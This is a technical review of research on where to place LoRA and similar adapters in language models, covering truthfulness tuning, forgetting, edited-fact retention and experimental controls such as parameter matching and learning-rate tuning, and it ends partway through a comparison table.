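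For TruthfulQA, they trained about 3% of the heads with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred answers were true and the rejected ones false. They tested the model on held-out questions.

To find out whether the choice of heads mattered, they kept the second stage the same and changed only the heads. They tried random heads, heads from the layers with the best probes, and the heads that ITI would choose. They also borrowed heads that their own method had selected for two other tasks: MQuAKE, which asks what would follow from an imagined change to a fact, and CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships in a short story. These are the MC1 scores:

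| Heads trained | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 31.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Random | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| From the best-probed layers | 46.7 | 52.6 | 31.5 |
| Best-probed heads (ITI) | 56.7 | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| LoFiT's choice for TruthfulQA | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| LoFiT's choice for MQuAKE | 54.7 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| LoFiT's choice for CLUTRR | 55.2 | 47.1 | 51.2 |

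The choice of heads matters. LoFiT's own choice was best in all three models, and borrowed heads were significantly worse, even worse than random ones in Llama 2 13B. But random heads still achieved most of LoFiT's gain over the original model, with 61% of it in Llama 2 7B, 82% in Gemma and 91% in Llama 2 13B.

Probe accuracy was useful for choosing individual heads, at least in Llama 2 7B, where the heads ITI chose beat random heads by more than ten points. In the other two models, the advantage was about two points or less. Probe accuracy was unreliable for choosing layers. In Llama 2 13B, heads from the layers with the highest probe accuracy improved the score by only 2.4 points, compared with 25.2 for random heads.

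That failure may be due more to concentrating the trained heads in one layer than to using probes to choose them. Choosing by layer puts nearly all the heads in one layer, while a random choice spreads them over the whole model. A fair test would compare the layer with the best probe results to a randomly chosen layer. In the Norvessa experiments, small changes in every layer similarly taught facts better than larger changes in a few.

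The heads that LoFiT selected clustered in neighbouring layers, but in the two Llama models the clusters were in different places for different tasks. Gemma had a different pattern. Yin and colleagues conclude that no single set of heads is best for every task.

### Giving more rank to truth-related modules

Li, Mao and Wang (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Truthfulness-driven Rank-adaptive LoRA*, apply the same idea to LoRA. Their method, RaLFiT, trains adapters throughout the model but gives them different ranks. It first fits a probe to the output of each layer's attention and of each MLP, again using true and false TruthfulQA answers. It converts the probe's accuracy into a score that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe, then divides up a fixed total rank in proportion:

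c_i = 2 × |accuracy_i − 0.5|

rank_i = total rank × c_i^α / Σ c_j^α

With α = 0, every adapter gets the same rank, and a larger α puts more of the rank in the modules with the best probes. The main experiments trained the adapters with DPO, using α = 1 and an average rank of 8.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, truthfulness probes on attention in some middle layers reached about 80% accuracy, while probes on most MLPs were close to chance. Li, Mao and Wang found near-chance MLP probes only in Llama 2, so this result doesn't show that truthfulness depends on attention in general. In the other Llama models they tested, probes on both attention and MLPs predicted truthfulness well in the middle layers and less well in the first and last few.

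The gains over LoRA with equal ranks are small:

| Llama-2-7B-chat | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 33.7 | 51.3 | 64.1 | 85.1 | 54.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, equal ranks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 69.5 | 83.9 | 58.3 |
| DPO, equal ranks | 57.8 | 75.2 | 81.6 | 93.8 | 76.5 |
| DPO, ranks set by probes | 60.2 | 77.8 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 77.4 |

Setting ranks by probe accuracy added 2.4 points to MC1, or about 20 of the 817 questions. Changing the training objective from ordinary fine-tuning to DPO added almost 17 points. Adaptive ranks added about one point in Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Li, Mao and Wang give no error bars, so the smallest gains could be noise, though adaptive ranks helped in every model and with three different choices of weight matrix.

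They did not test a random or reversed allocation of ranks, so it is hard to credit the probes for the gain over equal ranks. In Llama 2, following the probes moves rank from the MLPs to attention. Giving every attention module the same higher rank, or using any uneven allocation, might work equally well. Testing a reversed allocation, with the highest ranks for the modules with the worst probes, would be especially informative, because if it also beat equal ranks, probe accuracy would not be the reason for the gain.

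Neither RaLFiT nor LoFiT directly tests whether early, middle or late adapters are best for truthfulness. Yin and colleagues restricted RED, another method that trains scaling factors and offsets, to the upper half of the layers. This lowered Llama 2 7B's average score from 62.4% to 58.9%. However, the tasks were common-sense reasoning, question answering and maths, and the restriction also halved the number of trained parameters.

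### More knowledge or different answers?

LoFiT's offsets are too simple to contain many new facts. In Llama 2 7B, the main version trained an offset of 128 numbers for each of 32 heads, 4,096 numbers in total, and added the same offsets for every question. Yet this doubled the MC1 score on hundreds of unseen questions, so the offsets must have changed a more general tendency in how the model ranks answers.

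The results on other tests point the same way. Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA and then gave it multiple-choice versions of two trivia datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and MMLU, a test of academic subjects:

| Training on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA MC1 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| ITI | 40.0 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
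| LoRA | 51.3 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| LoFiT | 54.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |

LoFiT gained more than 20 points on TruthfulQA but at most 1.5 on the others. ITI lowered scores on all three, although Li and colleagues had found gains of 1.5 to 4.7 points on the same datasets with the original LLaMA-7B. Whether scores on other datasets rise or fall therefore seems to depend on the model. RaLFiT raised the original Llama 2 model's scores on two reasoning tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by 4.4 and 1.2 points, but LoRA with equal ranks did about as well, so the adaptive ranks helped only on the benchmark used to set them.

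The improvement in truthfulness could still be real despite these results, because a model could get better at avoiding plausible falsehoods without learning the facts that trivia questions test.

Refusals explain only some of the gains. In Llama 2 13B, ITI raised the truthful score from 38.6% to 46.9%, but informativeness fell so much that the combined score barely moved, from 36.3% to 36.8%. With LoFiT, the informative score fell only from 93.9% to 90.7%, and the combined score rose to 61.2%. RaLFiT made answers more informative than the original model's. Refusals can also raise multiple-choice scores, because "I have no comment" is a true reference answer to many of the questions, so a model that assigns it more probability can gain on MC2.

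A change in answer style is harder to rule out. DPO trains a model to prefer true reference answers over false ones. The multiple-choice scores measure almost the same preference, on new questions whose answers were written by the same people. If their true answers tend to be more cautious or to contradict the premise of the question, a model could learn to favour such answers whether or not they are true.

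Lin and colleagues created questions that could help test this. They changed one to three words in TruthfulQA questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, where the obvious answer is usually right. After training, a model should do worse on these questions if it has merely learned to distrust the obvious answer, but should still do well if it has learned to resist misconceptions.

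## What do early, middle and late adapters do to other skills and to existing knowledge?

The best depth for an adapter depends on the skill being trained. Middle layers worked best for school maths in one study, while adapters in the last five layers were enough to make text less repetitive in another. The evidence on existing knowledge is weaker, and researchers have attributed forgetting to both the lowest and the highest layers. The clearest result is that facts edited into one layer survive later fine-tuning better when that layer stays frozen.

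### Maths and the middle layers

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared LoRA adapters in different fifths of OLMo 2, a family of open models, with adapters in every layer. These are the percentages of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | All layers | Best window |
|---|---:|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28 | 37.5 (second fifth from the bottom) |
| OLMo2-13B | 27 | 30 (middle three fifths) |
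| OLMo2-32B | 29 | 32 (second and third fifths) |

Adapters in only the bottom fifth of layers scored 22% in the 13B model and 25% in the 32B model. In a 1B model, adapters in only the top fifth scored 13.5%, compared with 19% for adapters in all layers.

The study's headline gain of 10.2% comes from the 7B model. The other two gains are about three points, and the best window was different each time. Picking the best of several windows after seeing their scores also tends to exaggerate its advantage.

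A finer comparison used ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. The researchers trained adapters in one tenth of OLMo2-13B at a time:

| Tenth, from the bottom | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy (%) | 45.0 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 38.2 |

The study recommends training layers between 20% and 80% of the way up the model. Its scores support a narrower range, since the seventh tenth of the layers scored no higher than the first, and the eighth scored lower. Testing very narrow windows also makes the top layers look weaker than they are. Trained together, the whole top third reached 45.5%, less than two points below the middle third.

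Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, found instead that adapters in higher layers improved maths more. They trained an adapter in one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time on a large set of maths problems, then tested the model on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. The gains were only around one or two percentage points. The two results needn't conflict, because a window of several layers may build up a change that no single layer can make.

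### Repetition and the last five layers

*Beyond Temperature* studied hyperfitting, a training method that reduces repetition in a model's writing. A small model often gets stuck repeating itself when it always picks the most probable next token. Hyperfitting trains the model on only 2,000 texts for 260 passes, until the training loss is almost zero. The method gets its name because this would normally count as severe overfitting.

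The researchers compared adapters in all layers with adapters in the last five. They measured the type-token ratio, which is the number of different tokens in a text divided by its length:

| Model | Original | All layers | Last five layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.400 | 0.508 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.315 | 0.575 | 0.591 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.311 | 0.634 | 0.600 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.276 | 0.559 | 0.608 |

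Late adapters scored higher in two models and lower in the other two. The standard errors are about 0.02, so none of these differences is clearly larger than the noise. Another language model compared 200 pairs of texts from the two Qwen versions and chose the late adapters' text 57.3% of the time, mainly because it was more coherent.

Adapting the last five layers is therefore enough to reduce repetition, but the study doesn't show whether they are the best layers to adapt, because it has no early or middle adapters for comparison. The type-token ratio is also a crude measure of quality, since a string of random words would score very well on it.

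Adapters near the output can produce this improvement, perhaps because most of it comes from reordering tokens that the lower layers had already made likely. In TinyLlama, 61% of the tokens that the fully hyperfitted model selected were already the original model's top prediction, and another 26% were among its top ten.

But training only five layers didn't reduce the change in behaviour. TinyLlama's first choice matched the original model's 51.7% of the time with late adapters and 52.3% with adapters in all layers. Freezing most of a model's weights evidently doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay mostly the same.

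### Layers that separate right answers from wrong ones

Rao (2026), in *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers*, chose layers by how much the model's internal vectors differ between correct and incorrect answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the differences were largest in layers 23–31, the last nine of 32 (numbered from 0). Rao also adjusted how attention encodes token positions, which had the most influence in layers 0–9. Two reasonable measures of a layer's importance can therefore rank the layers of the same model in almost opposite order (here, with a correlation of −0.735).

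Rao then tried the LoRA adapters and the position adjustments at different depths. Placing both in the late layers beat the other placements by 4 to 16 percentage points across six benchmarks covering academic knowledge, science, maths and code.

The performance test is better evidence for late adapters than the measure Rao used to choose the layers. The model has mostly settled on an answer by the final layers, so we would expect right and wrong answers to look different there regardless of which layers worked out the answer. Neither of the two groups includes layers 10–22, so better performance from late layers than from early ones is little evidence about the middle layers.

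### Why the best layers differ

These studies mostly made different comparisons. *Beyond Temperature* tested whether late adapters can replace adapters in all layers, and Rao mainly compared late layers with early ones. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared middle windows with both ends of the model and with all layers, so it is the most informative of the three about middle layers.

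The tasks probably need different kinds of change too. A model can avoid repetition just by outputting a different word from those it already gives a high probability. To solve a maths problem, it has to compute something new and then put it into words, so it helps to make the change in the middle, where the layers above can use the result. In the experiments with Norvessa, middle adapters were also better than early or late ones at transferring causal rules and procedures. But late adapters did well on Rao's benchmarks, which include maths, so the type of task can't fully explain the results.

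### Do the lower layers hold the knowledge worth protecting?

A common recommendation is to leave the lower layers unchanged because they hold a model's general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues based their version of this recommendation on causal tracing, but they added the noise to random tokens instead of a subject's name and summed the recovered probability over every token of the right answer. The strongest effects were in the lower layers of Llama 2 7B, but higher up in models trained further on maths or code.

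Zhang and colleagues concluded that world knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and that fine-tuning puts task knowledge in the higher ones. However, the prompts tested maths, code and common-sense reasoning, so the traces are at best indirect evidence about factual knowledge. The traces also don't show which layers are safe to train.

Their method, L2-LoRA, adds a penalty for changing each layer's weights:

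loss = task loss + η Σ s_ℓ ‖ΔW_ℓ‖²

ΔW_ℓ is the change that LoRA makes to layer ℓ, s_ℓ sets how strongly the penalty protects that layer, and η sets the penalty's overall strength. In principle, s_ℓ comes from the tracing results, but the researchers used a fixed schedule to save computing time. In that schedule, s_ℓ is 1 in the lowest third of the layers, falls through the middle third and stays low in the top third.

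Training Llama-7B on common-sense questions with ordinary LoRA lowered its score on MMLU, used here to test what it retained, from 29.8% to 23.1%. With L2-LoRA, the score fell only to 28.3%. The model also learned the new task better with L2-LoRA, scoring 65.6% on one of the task's tests, compared with 61.3% with ordinary LoRA.

The retention result is weaker than it looks. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the original model scored less than five points above that. A score of 23.1% probably means the model had stopped answering multiple-choice questions sensibly, whatever it still knew. L2-LoRA's advantage also almost vanished when Zhang and colleagues trained the model on maths and then on general instructions, with LoRA scoring 23.3% and L2-LoRA 23.6%.

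There is also no comparison with a penalty of equal strength on every layer, so the benefit could come from making smaller changes overall.

In a simpler experiment that gives better evidence, Zhang and colleagues unfroze a few layers at the bottom or top of Llama 2 7B and trained them on maths. AddSub is a set of addition and subtraction problems.

| Layers trained | MMLU | AddSub |
|---|---:|---:|
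| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 2 | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 4 | 41.45 | 4.05 |
| Lowest 6 | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| Highest 2 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| Highest 4 | 43.68 | 14.68 |
| Highest 6 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Training the highest layers taught the model more than training the lowest layers and did almost no damage, so the gap in damage can't be due to the highest layers learning less. But training the lowest layers did less damage when more of them were trained. If each of those layers held its own share of the knowledge, training more of them should have done more damage. Perhaps the lowest two layers couldn't learn the task by themselves, and training distorted them without teaching the model the task.

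### Or is it the upper layers that forget?

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* makes nearly the opposite claim, that forgetting happens mainly in the top layers. Its main evidence is that fine-tuning changes these layers most. In OLMo2-13B, the last layer's weights changed about twice as much as those in the early layers. But a large change doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge was lost, because the top layers may change a lot just to produce a new style of answer.

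The study's direct test of retention used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. On one set of instructions, the perplexity of OLMo2-13B was 14.53 before fine-tuning. It rose least, to 14.54, with adapters in the middle layers (the third and fourth fifths). It rose to 14.61 with adapters in the bottom fifth, 14.65 in the top fifth and 14.70 in all layers. However, the largest increase was little more than 1%, and predicting instructions is a poor test of factual knowledge.

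The LSTMem experiments with new facts, described earlier, are stronger evidence against training the late layers. Late-layer training made the model lose about 20 percentage points more of its unrelated facts than early-layer training did. The gap in the maths experiment was much smaller and favoured the late layers.

Differences in what the model was learning could explain the contradiction. A late adapter may learn a new fact by making its answer more likely, and similar questions could then trigger the same answer. Training on maths problems doesn't teach the model competing answers to questions about the world.

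### Learning a format without learning new facts

Experiments that separate the two kinds of learning support this explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 16,000 short factual questions, half of which the model could already answer. They then tested it on other factual questions it could answer before training, and counted any new mistake as a hallucination.

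They froze parts of the model by type of module, across all layers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts used in training | Other known facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| MLPs only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

With only attention trained, the model learned how to answer the questions and kept most of the old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. With only the MLPs trained, it learned and forgot almost exactly as much as with everything trained. The model forgot little when it trained on familiar facts alone (last row), so the new facts caused the forgetting.

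This is useful when a developer wants to teach a model a format without having it pick up facts from the examples. Attention can still learn facts, though. The LSTMem adapters were only on attention matrices, and they learned new facts fairly well. Kaplan and colleagues also write that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters avoided forgetting only when a single attention matrix was trained, not all of attention. That fits poorly with their detailed results, in which models retained facts as well after training the whole attention block as after training any single matrix.

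In a more realistic test, the 1.5B model was trained on 15,000 general instructions. A judge model rated its answers better than reference answers 38.8% of the time before training, 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.2% after attention-only training. Factual accuracy was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86.0% after attention-only training. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the drop after ordinary fine-tuning represents about six answers.

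### Why some new facts do more damage

Kaplan and colleagues also found that forgetting depends on how closely new subjects resemble old ones. They taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from "Bergamo" and "Pasadena", while others had random codes. Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points after training on a million facts about places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 points after a million facts about places with codes.

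They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject to an answer. Learning that subject *new* has answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject by

change = η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the output directions for the two answers, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The vectors k_new and k_old represent the new and old subjects. The first part sets the size and direction of the change, and the second sets how much it affects the old subject. If Bergadena's vector resembles Milan's, then learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan.

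The formula is a simplified account of the whole network and does not predict which layers are safest to train. It does suggest that harm depends on the set of facts as well as on depth, so a late adapter could do little harm with one set and a lot with another.

It also explains why limiting weight changes may not protect knowledge very well. A penalty on the size of a change doesn't depend on whether the change affects Milan. In the main experiment, a penalty on moving away from an earlier copy of the weights raised accuracy on other known facts only from 78.0% to 80.9%. LoRA with rank 64 reached 83.4%. Kaplan and colleagues did better with self-distillation. They briefly trained the model on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalized differences from the copy's output probabilities while the model learned the new facts. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts and kept 90.8% of the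 other known facts. They didn't test a penalty that varies with depth, so their results are a reason to doubt L2-LoRA's approach but don't refute it.

### New facts and TruthfulQA

Even a very small adapter can harm performance on other tasks. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between one and 3,000 facts it did not know. The model learned up to 500 facts almost perfectly, but its MC1 score on TruthfulQA fell below the original model's. The study did not compare adapters at different depths.

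TruthfulQA scores dropped sharply when the number of learned facts rose from one to ten, then recovered slightly at 100, so the damage did not grow steadily with the number of facts. The researchers sorted about 21,000 questions by how reliably the model answered them. After it learned ten facts, 24.5% of the questions had moved to a worse category and only 2.1% to a better one. After 500 facts, the figures were 19.5% and 9.6%.

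After training on ten facts, the model kept repeating the same answers. It gave its most common answer, "Alençon", 9,393 times, while the original model gave its most common answer 661 times. The researchers trained for ten passes in batches of 16, so the model received only about ten updates, all from the same few examples and at a high learning rate. The repetition may therefore be due as much to these training settings as to the facts themselves.

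The model also stopped responding that it didn't know the answer. The number of these refusals fell from 3,189 before training to 758 after it learned one fact and zero after it learned ten. Because refusals can raise TruthfulQA scores, a lower score could partly reflect fewer refusals as well as lost knowledge.

Adding paraphrases of the new facts to the training data raised TruthfulQA scores, and adding facts the model already knew often reduced forgetting. But adding ten examples of either kind for each new fact lowered MMLU scores significantly. Preserving a model's knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning may each require different training data, whichever layers one trains.

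### What later training does to an edited fact

Facts that researchers have edited into a model are more fragile than those it learned in its original training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, changed 50 facts in GPT-2 XL with several editing methods, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data. They removed any training text that shared important words with the facts they were testing.

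One edit made the model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 99.2%. That probability fell to 29.7% after less than half a pass through the new training data, and after two passes the model's first choice was Intel. The right answer, Microsoft, did not return to the top three, so later training had not simply restored the old fact.

Facts from original training lasted much better than edited ones, even though the model was less sure of them. The model got all 100 such facts right before editing and about 80 afterward, and the later fine-tuning hardly changed that number. High confidence in an edited fact evidently doesn't mean that it will last.

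Wen and Zhang then tested whether it mattered which layers were trained. They edited facts at layer 10 of 48, using either ROME or fine-tuning of that layer, and then trained only a window of five layers. The model kept the fewest edited facts when the window was centred on layer 10, and more when the window was further away. It lost about the same share of its original facts wherever the window was.

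In a second test, they made the edits at layer 1 and trained only the layers above 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edited facts survived when training started at a higher layer. When they trained only the layers above 40, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. All versions had to reach the same performance on the new data, which took more training when fewer layers could change, so the models with frozen layers didn't keep their edits just by learning less.

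Wen and Zhang suggest that an edit is concentrated in one layer while original knowledge is spread over many. This fits their results, although the edit is in that layer only because the editing method put it there.

### Is it safer to leave the lower layers alone?

Whether fine-tuning preserves earlier knowledge edits depends on which layers the editing method changed. ROME and MEMIT usually change fairly low layers, so freezing those layers should help preserve their edits. But Wen and Zhang also used MALMEN, which changed layers 43–48 of GPT-2 XL, so freezing only the lower layers would still let fine-tuning alter those edits.

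There is no good general case for leaving the lower layers untrained to protect original knowledge. The maths experiment with Llama 2 supports doing so, because training the lowest layers lowered MMLU scores by up to 3.6 points, while training the highest caused almost no loss. The window experiment with GPT-2 XL found no such pattern, but it tested only 100 original facts, too few to detect a difference of that size reliably. The LSTMem experiment found much more forgetting after training the late layers. Freezing the lower layers preserves how they process a question, but the layers above can still learn to give a different answer.

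The choice of training data may matter more than the choice of layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with short factual questions, the model retained the most existing knowledge when they trained every weight and left facts that were new to the model out of the training data.

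## How should a comparison of early, middle and late adapters be controlled?

To compare adapter sites fairly, researchers should match the number of trained parameters and tune the learning rate at each site. They should measure results both at equal training loss and after equal numbers of steps, and compare each site with random sets of layers. If a model correctly answers "no" when a fact doesn't apply, they also need to check that it doesn't answer "no" to everything. The experiments with new facts described so far each lack some of these controls, which is one reason their disagreements are hard to settle.

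### Counting the trained parameters

For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, LoRA trains a matrix A with r × d_in weights and a matrix B with d_out × r weights. Together they have

parameters = r(d_in + d_out)

LoRA can adapt seven matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Three of them belong to the MLP, because Llama expands the vector in two separate ways (gate and up), multiplies the results together and then compresses them (down). At rank 8, the counts are:

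| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | LoRA parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Attention key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 40,960 |
| Attention value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 40,960 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| MLP gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 147,456 |
| MLP up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 147,456 |
| MLP down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 147,456 |
| Whole layer | | | 655,360 |

Adapters on all seven matrices therefore have 20,971,520 parameters in 32 layers and 5,242,880 in eight.

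Early, middle and late windows of eight layers have the same number of adapter parameters if they use the same rank and adapt the same matrices. The count becomes a problem when researchers compare windows of different lengths, a window with the full stack, or different types of module. For example, attention-only adapters have less than half as many parameters as MLP-only adapters of the same rank.

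There are two ways to match a window with the full stack:

| Matching rule | Rank in 8 layers | Rank in 32 layers | Total parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Per layer | 8 | 8 | 5,242,880 and 20,971,520 |
| In total, small budget | 8 | 2 | 5,242,880 each |
| In total, large budget | 32 | 8 | 20,971,520 each |

A comparison can match the number of adapter parameters per layer, which tests what a developer loses by leaving adapters out of some layers, or in total, which tests where a fixed number of parameters helps most. Ramnauth and Scassellati found much the same pattern with both methods. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which also matched totals, low-rank adapters in every layer usually reached a lower loss than higher-rank adapters in a few layers.

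Equal parameter counts don't guarantee an equal ability to learn. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) trained one matrix of each LoRA pair and froze the other. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, training B at rank 1 used 645,120 parameters and reached 53.5% accuracy on a set of science questions, while training A at rank 2 used 1,017,856 parameters and reached 44.7%.

The adapter's rank can also change which layers look promising. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used gradients to estimate how much each layer of two GPT-2 models could reduce the loss. Across three datasets, the correlations between layer rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 for ranks 1 and 4, and from 0.88 to 0.96 for ranks 4 and 8. A comparison of layers at a single very low rank may therefore not hold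 at higher ranks.

### How rank changes the size of the update

If α is fixed, changing the rank also changes the multiplier α/r in LoRA's update, (α/r)BA. With α at 16, the multiplier is 8 at rank 2, 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. The update need not shrink in proportion, because BA is a sum of 32 rank-one pieces at rank 32, compared with eight at rank 8. Setting α to twice the rank, which *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes as common, keeps the multiplier at 2, but a higher rank then tends to produce a larger update at the same learning rate.

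*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives the consequences for the usual form of LoRA, in which B starts at zero:

- With the multiplier proportional to 1/r, as when α is fixed, the best learning rate does not depend on the rank.
- With a constant multiplier, as when α = 2r, the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√r.

Under the second convention, raising the rank from 8 to 32 should halve the best learning rate. The learning rates that *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) selected for maths training with α = 2r fit this well:

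| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |

From rank 2 to rank 512, the theory predicts a 16-fold fall, and the selected rate fell about 14-fold.

If a study uses the same learning rate at every rank, a fixed α is therefore the safer choice, which makes the missing α in the Norvessa experiments a little less worrying. If Ramnauth and Scassellati kept α fixed, the smaller multiplier at rank 32 probably didn't hinder those adapters much. If they kept α at twice the rank, the rank-32 adapters may have needed a lower learning rate than the rank-8 ones.

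### Tuning each site

A badly chosen learning rate can affect results far more than the adapters' depth. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, the average score of ordinary LoRA rose from 54.2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ to 90.8 at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The score barely changed between 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the search doesn't have to be very fine. But the average can be tolerable even when performance on one kind of question suffers. For example, Feng and colleagues found that two-hop reasoning worked only at some of the learning rates that taught the facts.

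Whether early and late layers need different learning rates is less clear. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this by training the first k layers, the last k layers or random sets of k layers. For each k, the three placements reached their lowest training loss at roughly the same learning rate, although the losses differed substantially. The best rate changed with k. This suggests that early and late windows of equal length can often share a learning rate, but that a window and the full stack can't. The best rate for transfer to new questions may differ from the best rate for training loss. Tuning the rate at every site avoids assuming that the training-loss result also holds for transfer.

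Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth give a good model of how to tune. For each configuration they usually tried six learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², each with two random seeds, and scored them on validation questions that did not appear in the test. They had set these rules in advance:

- If the best rate was at the edge of the range, they tried one more beyond it.
- If two rates scored within half a percentage point, they ran three more seeds to decide.
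- If the problem remained, they reported it. Over all their experiments, 128 selections ended in a tie and 34 at the edge of the range.

They then ran the main tests with eight new seeds. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) explains that the best rate looks too good when researchers score it on the seeds they used to choose it. The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. A larger search at one site gives more chances for a lucky score, so every site needs the same number of tries.

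### Equal steps and equal training loss

Even with well-tuned learning rates, adapters at some sites may learn more slowly. Xu and colleagues found that earlier layers often had more potential to reduce the loss but were harder to train. Activations in those layers varied strongly in some directions and weakly in others, so a step small enough for the strong directions made little progress in the weak ones. After a fixed number of steps, late adapters may have nearly converged while early ones still need more training.

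An advantage can disappear with more training. In the experiment with science questions, training B at rank 2 beat training A by 8.6 or 10.1 points after 49 steps, depending on how Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth set the frozen matrix. By the end of a run four times as long, the gap had closed.

Researchers can save each model several times during training to separate learning speed from other effects of adapter position. They can compare early, middle and late adapters after the same number of steps and again at the same loss on the training facts. If late adapters transfer better after equal steps but not at equal loss, their advantage comes mainly from learning faster. If they still transfer better at equal loss, their position affected what the model learned from the same examples. The early adapters in the Norvessa experiment may have just learned more slowly, so this control could change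 the conclusion.

Equal loss is an imperfect control too. A model can reach a low loss by memorizing the wording, and differences become hard to see once every loss is close to zero. Adapters at some sites may never reach the target loss. It is therefore better to compare sites at two or three levels of loss than at one, and to report which sites fail to reach each level.

### Covering the whole depth

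Researchers could include the eight layers that the Norvessa experiment skipped by using four adjacent windows: 1–8, 9–16, 17–24 and 25–32. Moving an eight-layer window up four layers at a time would give seven overlapping windows, starting at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25. If adapters on layers 21–28 did better than those on layers 25–32, being close to the output couldn't be the main reason for the late advantage.

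A moving window can't locate an effect precisely, since neighbouring windows share half their layers. Narrower windows locate it more precisely, but they can make a site look useless when it only needs more layers. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, training a single layer near the middle usually worked better than training one near either end, but that doesn't mean the middle eight layers would make the best window.

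### Comparing with random layers

Many methods choose which layers to train by some measure of their importance. To show that the measure works, training the selected layers has to give better results than training randomly chosen layers, as well as better results than training all layers, because training fewer layers can itself change the result. Importance can mean how much the model depends on a layer or how much fine-tuning changes it. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) notes that a model may depend heavily on a layer that fine-tuning barely changes, and vice versa.

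Three studies compared chosen layers with the same number of random ones, with mixed results:

- Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, chose layers that turn the residual-stream vector the most. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on maths and used common-sense questions to measure retention.
- *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) used probes to choose layers 28–35 of a 36-layer Qwen model and trained them on a scheduling task.
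- *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) chose 12 of 36 layers by their importance in the original model and trained them on Chinese instructions.

| Study | Measure | Chosen layers | Random layers | All layers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pang and colleagues | Maths accuracy (%) | 52.2 | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Pang and colleagues | Common-sense accuracy (%) | 31.8 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
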